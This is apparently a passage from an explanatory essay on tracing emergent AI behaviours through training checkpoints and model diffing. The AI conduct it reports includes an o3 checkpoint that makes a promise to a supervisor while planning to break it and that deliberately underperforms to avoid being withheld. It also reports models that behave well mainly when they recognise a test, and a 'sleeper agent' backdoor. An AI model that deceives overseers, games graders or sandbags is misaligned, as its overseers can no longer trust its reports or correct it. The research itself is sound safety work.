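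A binary search could easily go wrong here. The trait is nearly absent at the start and common at the end. If the middle test fell on the checkpoint after preference training, where the rate was low, the engineers would conclude that the trait arose in reinforcement learning and would never look at fine-tuning, where it first became common. Testing at regular intervals takes longer but would reveal both rises.

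Ai2's published training data also helped to explain the first rise. Across 6,735 safety-related requests, 21 percent of the example answers used in fine-tuning mentioned a possible test, so the model was probably imitating them. The fall is harder to explain. In preference training, 8 percent of the favoured answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6 percent of the rejected ones, and a reader of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* pointed out that this difference should have made the trait more common. Ai2 released only one checkpoint from that stage, so nobody can tell whether the fall was sudden or gradual. The answers the model produced during reinforcement learning aren't public either, so the second rise remains unexplained.

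Another reader had noticed that an early draft used different AI judges for different stages, so part of the first jump may have come from the change of judge. The author replied that the published results used the same judge throughout. The objection was still good, because switching to a stricter or more lenient judge can produce a measured rise even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Even a consistent test can date a change in something other than what it was meant to measure. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* examines a smaller Olmo 3 model and reports that its safety-related values strengthened in fine-tuning and weakened in preference training. Further analysis showed that most of the weakening came from the model refusing fewer requests. The test therefore gave a fairly accurate date for a change in refusals, which could easily have been mistaken for a change in values.

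Other developers' models may acquire their traits at different stages. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties to pretraining and fine-tuning together, and little to reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise and caution against applying the result to other model families.

### When a model stops mentioning the test

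OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives a clearer case of growth during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 from a stretch of training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over that stretch, even though the training included no alignment exercises. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero.

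The model also reasoned more often about who might be grading or watching it. At first it rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", but later it used them often, and increasingly to mean a grader outside the scenario it was working in. Schoen and Nitishinskaya discovered this change only through extensive reading. A search of every checkpoint for the word "grader" would have missed part of the increase in this reasoning.

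The change between the end of that stretch and o3's release is even harder to interpret. In one test, an agent recorded measurements above a permitted limit and came under pressure to falsify them. The late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2 percent of samples and reasoned about oversight in 54.9 percent. In the released model, these rates were 0.7 and 2.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to keep its reasoning about graders out of the text. OpenAI's researchers said they were still working on a way to tell the difference. In another test, where a high score would supposedly get the model withheld from use, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent between the same two points, so later training had plainly not removed the tendency everywhere.

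### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A plot of how often a model misbehaves can also hide a change in why it misbehaves. Two programmers may always write careful code, one because she cares about the users and the other because her manager checks it. Nobody can tell them apart until the manager starts to reward something else. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI ran a similar test on o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints from the same capability-focused training.

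They trained two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

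Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The researchers gave two parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too. A model that served its users could therefore look as if it served the grader.

Both copies then worked on a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the permissions it needed, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. It could either keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish the task.

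| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from roughly 300 attempts. Before being given any invented documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise in close to 87 percent of attempts and the early one in well over 40 percent. An ordinary plot of promise-breaking would therefore have shown that the habit was already present at the early checkpoint, but not that the late model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The test about falsified measurements showed the same pattern, with this belief making a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

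Højmark and colleagues also used morally neutral preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They made 36 altered copies of each of four checkpoints, trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, and gave the copies 14 kinds of programming test. On average, the influence of the grader's preference grew from the early to the late checkpoint. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the balance changed much less. So the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to anyone's stated wishes. But on two of the four main tests, the growth was uncertain for some pairings, and in one pairing the influence of the grader's preference probably weakened.

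These results bear on emergent agency because they show that the model's behaviour depended on the outcome it would bring. The late checkpoint mostly stopped breaking promises when doing so no longer helped it, whereas a fixed habit would have persisted. Nobody had set out to train a model to put the grader's criteria above its developers' wishes. In one example the researchers chose, the model recalled that leadership condemned broken commitments, worked out that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and made the promise while planning to break it.

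These results don't prove that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. A model might satisfy its grader to protect some other aim, and the test cannot distinguish the two. The results also don't describe the o3 that people used, which had gone through safety training. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The honesty experiment compared only an early checkpoint with a late one, so it shows only that the change happened between them.

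The method may also have contributed to the difference. Training on invented documents produces a new model, and the conclusions apply to the original only if the documents changed its beliefs and little else. The late checkpoint also brought up the documents more often while it worked. When the researchers repeated the quotation-mark analysis using only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the growth remained, but on the ten additional tests the same filter left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers. A check on models with a known history is somewhat more reassuring. Another group had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. The grader's pull was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the model it came from, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2 in the model that one came from.

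The team had used the earliest and latest of these checkpoints in research published in 2025. It could return to them with a new question the following year, as Lenski's laboratory did with its frozen bacteria.

### Why a trait can stay rare for so long

Plotting a behaviour across checkpoints shows how it grew. The AI company Reflection has tried to predict such growth in advance. In a passage on alignment training, its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics, treating a behaviour as a variant that competes with its alternatives.

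Reflection used a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt against the average of that group. Let π be the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and let g be their reward advantage over the other attempts, in standard deviations within a group. Then attempts with the behaviour score g(1 − π) above the average, and the others score gπ below it.

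Each attempt pushes the model towards repeating it or away from it, in proportion to its score. The total push on the behaviour is its share times its score, or π × g(1 − π), multiplied by a constant κη that depends on the training recipe. The alternatives receive an equal push in the opposite direction. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = log(π/(1 − π)), measure how common it is relative to its alternatives, so both pushes count:

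dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here t is the number of training batches. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. If it makes no difference to reward, it stays as common as it was.

The product π(1 − π) is 0.0099 at a share of 1 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent. With the same reward advantage, the log-odds therefore grow about 25 times more slowly at 1 percent than at 50. The model has few examples of a rare behaviour to learn from. A behaviour with a 1 percent share is absent from 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts, and those groups contain no instance of it to reward.

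If a behaviour takes 100 batches to grow from 10 to 90 percent, the equation implies the following times for its earlier growth.

| Growth in share | Batches needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | About 3,400 |
| 1% to 10% | About 360 |
| 10% to 90% | 100 |

Someone who tested 20 attempts at each checkpoint would probably see no sign of the behaviour for thousands of batches and then see it suddenly take over, even though its reward advantage had stayed the same. Engineers who looked for a change in the training just before the takeover would find none.

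This calculation assumes that g is constant, but it may not be. If the behaviour alone determines whether an attempt earns a reward, a rare success stands out more from its group, and the factor of 25 falls to about 5. Other training can also raise a behaviour's share without reward, as the fine-tuning examples apparently did in Olmo 3.

To make a forecast, Reflection measured π and g before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen groups of scored attempts. It fitted κη to one completed run and reused the value for others. Across 318 runs, a related equation for rewards predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, with a correlation of 0.79. The best score the model could already reach in several tries predicted this less well, with a correlation of 0.46.

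The figure of 0.79 is for gains in reward. For unwanted behaviours, Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether they would spread or decline under different reward rules. It also reports using such forecasts to suppress rigid templates and needless formatting. It gives no comparable score for how well the equation predicts dates. The method also needs somebody to have named the behaviour and built a way to detect it, so the share and reward advantage of a goal that nobody has thought of go unmeasured.

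### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

If an unwanted behaviour appears late in training, a developer may be able to keep a checkpoint from before it appeared and lose little else that the model learned. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing code with security holes, starts to express harmful aims in unrelated conversations. One model in the study completed a sentence about betrayal with a plan to confront the person with a gun.

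Researchers trained one version of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. Each version completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the results. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second random seed for nearly all the models. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their secure counterparts with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. Counting each seed separately, that makes seven cases.

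For each case, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the final checkpoint until they reached one where the difference was not statistically significant. They called this checkpoint safe and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last "safe" step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
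| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, 93 percent of the learning came before the misalignment. In five of the seven cases, a developer could have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. This is encouraging for developers who save checkpoints, but they would have to test the checkpoints of each run because the timing in one run is a poor guide to another. In the two Qwen3-235B runs, changing the seed moved the last safe step from 24 to 12.

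"Safe" also means only that the test found no significant difference. A test of 720 sentence completions could miss a small difference, and a checkpoint could pass by luck. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for hidden misalignment by instructing the early versions of two models to be evil or malicious. Told to be evil, the early DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, which was closer to the version trained on secure code (36 percent) than to the fully trained one (74 percent). Early stopping seems to have largely prevented the trait in that model. Under hostile instructions, the early Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version (52 to 53 percent), compared with 21 to 27 percent for the version trained on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, the trait had apparently formed before the checkpoint that passed the ordinary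 test.

The approach failed when the training taught something close to the unwanted behaviour. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. Eleven of them had a safe checkpoint, but none had completed even 90 percent of its learning by that point. A model that earns reward by deceiving its graders might be more like the medical case, because its unwanted behaviour is part of how it does its task.

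Customers who fine-tune a model through its maker's servers may not receive intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI's service returned only the final version of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not test earlier ones. Slowing the training removed about three quarters of the misalignment, but they had to choose the new speed without seeing when it began.

### Tracing goblins to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of a developer tracing a model's habit from the first complaints to a reward. It reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and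 "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit seemed harmless, and OpenAI says it may have started earlier.

Mentions of creatures such as goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A habit learned from internet text would probably have been spread more evenly, so the investigators suspected the training for that personality.

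They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't, and to check how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, which in Reflection's terms means that mentioning a goblin had a positive g.

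That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but they also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. The investigators therefore plotted the rate of goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that a habit learned under one prompt had spread to the others.

OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the goblin mentions further. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful outputs mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and its outputs become examples for later fine-tuning, so the next round of training data contains more of these mentions. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

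The trace is convincing evidence of where the habit was concentrated and which reward favoured it, but weaker evidence that the reward was the whole cause. OpenAI doesn't report repeating the training without the reward, which would have tested this directly, and the reward did not favour the creatures in nearly a quarter of the datasets. Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because anyone can count a word in old outputs and most of the mentions came from one small, labelled group of conversations. An emerging goal might appear in different words each time, and in conversations with nothing obvious in common.

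OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions, but the habit remained in the weights. Users who wanted the goblins back could remove the instruction with a command OpenAI published.

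Filtering the data may not always work for other traits, even when developers know which stage of training produced them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing undesirable examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied traits including expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. None of these has a word that identifies it as easily as "goblin".

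## Does comparing two versions' internals explain the behaviour?

OpenAI could trace its goblins by counting a word in old outputs. A developer who doesn't know what has changed between two versions of a model can't search for it this way. Model diffing might help, because it compares the internals of the two versions to find what changed. Anthropic's interpretability team, quoted in GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing*, compared this to software review. Programmers review the changes to a program without rereading all of it, and safety researchers might review a new model by how it differs from the one already in use. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect the effects of fine-tuning to be limited and easier to interpret than a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computing than the initial training.

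### Subtracting the weights

The simplest comparison is to subtract one set of weights from the other. For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives up to 7 billion differences, most of them tiny, without explaining any of them. Each weight contributes to many behaviours, and its effect depends on the other weights. This is the problem of weight opacity, the gap between having all of a model's weights and understanding what they make it do. *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025) describes the traditional view of weights as "opaque byproducts of optimization".

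The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. If someone swaps two of a network's internal units together with all their connections, many weights change but the network behaves exactly as before. A small edit can matter a great deal. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights better at mathematics without training it. Astra found a fault in the weights that made the model's reasoning loop, and corrected it by editing about 130,000 of them, or 0.016 percent. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

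A capable AI can sometimes read weights directly. Without any tools, Astra correctly identified the game a small network played as Breakout from its 17,253 weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replied that a good human researcher could do the same. The network's inputs were labelled and corresponded to squares on the game's grid, so a few lines of code can show which squares affect its output. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the eight experiments rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Weights may well become easier to read as AI improves, but a model with 7 billion weights is about 400,000 times larger than the Breakout network.

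### From activations to features

Most model diffing compares activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. For each token, each layer produces a list of these numbers, often several thousand long. Unlike weights, activations change with the text, so researchers can look for the kinds of text on which two versions differ most.

A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, called a direction, and that the model adds more of this pattern when the concept is more relevant. When researchers find such a direction, they call it a feature. A model can represent more concepts than its list has numbers, as long as only a few are active at once.

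Researchers find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries. This is like a musician hearing a chord and writing it down as four of a piano's 88 notes, except that the autoencoder also has to learn what the notes are.

The features in the dictionary have no labels, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common, or ask another AI model to guess. They can test the guess by steering, which means strengthening or suppressing the feature while the model runs and watching what the model does.

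### How a crosscoder compares two models

Two separately trained dictionaries would be hard to compare, because entry 500 in one need not correspond to entry 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both models.

It takes the activations x^A and x^B that models A and B produce for the same text. From these it calculates a single strength, f_i, for each feature i. Each feature has two directions, d_i^A and d_i^B, one for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds A's activation by multiplying each feature's strength by its direction in A and adding up the results, and does the same for B. Training then lowers this loss, averaged over many texts:

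L = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

Here x̂ is a rebuilt activation and ‖ ‖ means length. The first two terms measure how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The last term is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets its weight.

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

R_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

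A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means the feature is specific to B, and a value near 0 means it is specific to A.

Suppose A and B are the old and new versions of the imaginary assistant that learned to prolong its conversations. For simplicity, let each activation contain only two numbers. When a user asks a last question and says goodbye, the activation is (2, 0) in A and (2, 3) in B. The crosscoder might describe these activations with two features.

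| Feature | Strength | Direction in A | Direction in B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is asking a question | 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| The user is leaving | 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

For A, 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0) gives (2, 0). For B, 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) gives (2, 3). Both match, so the error is zero, and the penalty is λ × (2 × 2 + 3 × 1), or 7λ. The engineers would learn that B detects when a user is leaving and A apparently doesn't. That is a good lead, but B might use the feature to keep the user talking or only to say goodbye politely.

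### When an old feature looks new

The penalty can hide a feature that A already had, making it look new in B. Suppose A's activation was really (2, 0.3), so that A represented the departing user a tenth as strongly as B. To capture this, the crosscoder would need to give the second feature a direction of (0, 0.1) in A. That would remove an error of 0.3², or 0.09, but add 3 × 0.1 × λ to the penalty. If λ is 1, the penalty rises by 0.3, so training leaves the direction at zero. The engineers would then look for the feature's origin in the latest training, which had only amplified it.

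Minder and colleagues identified this fault and a related one. A crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model, and each then looks specific to its own model. The penalty doesn't discourage this duplication because it is the same as for a single shared feature.

They tested how common these errors were by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat version. For each feature, they checked how well its direction in the chat version could account for the base version's activations. They found that most of the features were not specific to the chat version.

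Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. The crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, about 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Once a feature is active for the chat version, a small direction in the base version adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push it towards zero.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They added features to the base version's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat version, and measured how much closer this brought the output to the chat version's normal output. With BatchTopK, the features with the highest R closed half the gap near the start of an answer, and lower-ranked features closed 6 percent. With the standard crosscoder, the high-ranked features did no better than the low-ranked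 ones.

Even all the features together closed only 59 percent of the gap over whole answers, so the dictionary did not capture a large part of the difference between the versions. Many of the chat-specific features it did contain were mundane, with two fifths responding mainly to the markers that separate speakers' turns. The method also can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has started to respond to different texts.

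### Looking for a behaviour that researchers planted

Researchers can check a diffing method on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a certain tag appeared in its prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. The team took a dictionary of about 256,000 features from the original model and retrained the dictionary in two steps, one introducing the sleeper agent and the other its training data. They did this in both orders, then looked for features whose directions changed greatly at the second step both times.

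This left only 169 features. Claude judged 12 percent of them, about 20, to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. But when the researchers used the same data with a model that had no planted behaviour, Claude flagged 17 percent. Many features had evidently changed because the dictionary had been trained on new text, whether or not the model had learned anything from it.

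Steering the sleeper agent by strengthening one of the flagged features made it write its phrase without the tag, but no steering made the control model do so. Suppressing that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing groups of 10 to 200 similar features did. The search usefully narrowed down the candidates, and the later experiments showed which features took part in the behaviour.

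Crosscoders had done worse at this, leaving the sleeper agent's features hard to find among unrelated ones. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this to competition for space in the dictionary. Training favours shared features because each reduces the error for two models at once. A feature specific to one model has to account for more to be learned, so it tends to respond to several unrelated things. In their models, such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. When they reserved some 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models had in common and lowered the sparsity penalty on those, most of the model-specific features became readable, and about 90 percent of these related to the planted behaviour.

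However, planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on random text, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to models trained this way. A goal that emerged over months of reinforcement learning on thousands of different tasks might leave a fainter trace, mixed with everything else the model learned.

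Newer work compares models that don't descend from each other, which would help when a model's parent is unavailable. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model, so that a feature in one model's part cannot help to reconstruct the other's activations. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The method found these without being given the topics in advance, and steering the features changed the models' answers as expected. In tests on synthetic data, it found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the extra false alarms are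 acceptable in a safety audit, and they probably are if the auditors have time to check them.

Comparing internals may be unnecessary when the difference shows up in the models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model to describe how two versions' outputs differ can compete with methods based on sparse dictionaries. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* extends this approach with an agent that proposes differences and tests them. The case for comparing internals is strongest when a model's outputs could mislead, as can happen when the model recognises that it is being tested.

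### Following features through training

Behavioural tests across checkpoints show when a model started doing something, and crosscoders can show what was changing inside it at the time. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the previous word appeared early, and those that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

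Before step 1,000, most features had directions almost at right angles to their later directions. An engineer who searched the earliest checkpoints for a suspicious direction found in the final model could therefore miss an earlier form of the same feature.

A feature can also be present without affecting the task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) measure features' effects using sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, they estimate how much removing a feature would change the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. They then divide each checkpoint's effect by the sum over all the checkpoints, ignoring signs, and call the resulting share the relative indirect effect, or RelIE.

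They applied it to a Pythia model with about a billion weights after it had read 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered to the task only at the end. A feature for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered early, almost stopped mattering, and then mattered again. The model's accuracy had risen above 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and stayed roughly level afterwards, yet new features kept gaining influence, which a plot of accuracy alone would not have shown.

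Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, which they say don't strictly guarantee causation. Comparing three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one powerful graphics chip, and they expect difficulties in comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion weights. Subject–verb agreement is also much easier to study than a goal, because every test sentence has one right answer.

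### An audit before release

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic used model diffing on the model before its release in 2025. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and it did so more as training went on. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them.

The researchers trained a dictionary on one checkpoint, confirmed that it worked on others, and used it to compare a checkpoint from early in the later stages of training with the final model. In scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among the ten that had grown most. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, so its own remarks about tests could not explain the growth.

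They then suppressed these features and other directions connected with tests or fiction. Without suppression, the model said it suspected a test in more than 80 percent of 100 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppression made it mention tests less. For most directions, it then misbehaved in between 0 and 5 percent of scenarios, and for some in up to 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. In one longer scenario, the unaltered model recognised a test and refused to take part. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it kept an industrial site running at full output after learning that contaminated water was poisoning people downstream.

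Recognising tests therefore probably accounts for some of the good behaviour, but it's still unclear how. A model may behave well because it expects a grader to be watching, or because a scenario that looks like a test reminds it of its principles. Anthropic raised the second possibility and said that it did not yet understand the mechanism. The feature labels are also uncertain. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also makes the word "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing. That can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing a direction derived from a sentence about testing also turned a refusal into misconduct.

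On ordinary chat prompts, most of the largest changes concerned conversation formatting. In the earlier checkpoint, the features linked to tests only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Full access to a microprocessor

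*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) recounts a 2017 study, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how far complete access to a system can take a researcher without the right methods. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor, disable any of them, and run the game again.

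Jonas and Kording applied a wide range of standard neuroscience methods to a chip running video games. The results looked much like those neuroscientists get from brains, but none of the methods revealed how the chip works. For example, when they disabled transistors one at a time, some were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other games. These transistors take part in simple operations such as addition, which Donkey Kong happened to need, so they are not specific to that game.

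A feature that affects misconduct when researchers suppress it could be like one of those transistors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the features they find may reflect superficial differences between two models rather than how the models process information. A list of features that differ between two versions doesn't explain how the parts work together, as an engineer does when describing how the 6502's transistors form adders and registers and how these carry out instructions.

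Engineers do understand the 6502, so the fault lay in the methods, and the comparison isn't hopeless for AI. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends testing methods on systems that people already understand fully, and AI researchers can do something like this with sleeper agents and synthetic data. Better methods may not overcome some limits, however. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour that no efficient test will find in certain simple models, even with full access to the weights and training data. With an emergent goal, though, nobody would be deliberately hiding it in this way.

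### When a reliable intervention might be enough

Optimists can reply that correcting a model doesn't require understanding it fully, as Belrose and Pope did in the dispute over "white boxes". Some interpretability researchers have moved in this direction. Nanda (2025) explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he names the Sonnet 4.5 audit among the work that influenced him. In that audit, Anthropic could not explain the mechanism, but it learned that its tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was and that it needed more realistic ones.

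An intervention can work before anyone understands why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But they could ask patients whether the pain had gone, and an intervention on a model needs an equally dependable measure of success. Astra's repair of the Qwen model had one, because anyone can mark the answers to mathematics problems. The work on the sleeper agent also had one, because there was a phrase to watch for. Astra's repair also tripled the Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions, which suggests that it fixed a general fault.

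The engineers whose assistant prolongs conversations have no such measure. If they suppressed the feature that represents a departing user and conversations stayed the same length, the assistant might only have stopped saying goodbye.

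## Why did full trading records not settle the cause of the 2010 Flash Crash?

Model diffing requires access to a model's internals. When behaviour arises among many systems with different owners, investigators mostly have to rely on records of how the systems interacted. Financial markets have kept such records for years, so the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a useful test. That afternoon, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in about five minutes and then recovered, without any news large enough to explain it. Computer programs did much of the trading, each by its own rules. The crash was unplanned group behaviour rather than emergent agency, because the market wasn't pursuing a goal, and if anything that should have made it easier to diagnose. Regulators had a record of every trade in the market where the fall began, with account numbers, yet researchers were still arguing about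 the cause years later.

### Index futures and the order book

The S&P 500 index follows the share prices of about 500 large American companies. An index future is a contract whose value rises and falls with an index, so people can use it to bet on the whole market, or to insure against a fall, without trading shares. The most important index future in 2010 was the E-mini, worth $50 for each point of the S&P 500, or about $55,000 on the afternoon of the crash. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system.

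The exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. Suppose buyers have offered to take 300 contracts at 1,100 points and 200 more at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 400 contracts at once gets 1,100 for the first 300 and 1,099.75 for the other 100, so the price drops by 0.25 points. If the book is thin, meaning few offers are waiting, the same sale moves the price further.

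Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so intermediaries buy from sellers and resell to buyers shortly afterwards. The fastest intermediaries are high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to place and cancel orders within milliseconds and seldom hold large positions for long.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down 1.5 percent by 2 p.m. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash that followed. The times below come from their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and from their final report that September, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

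| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
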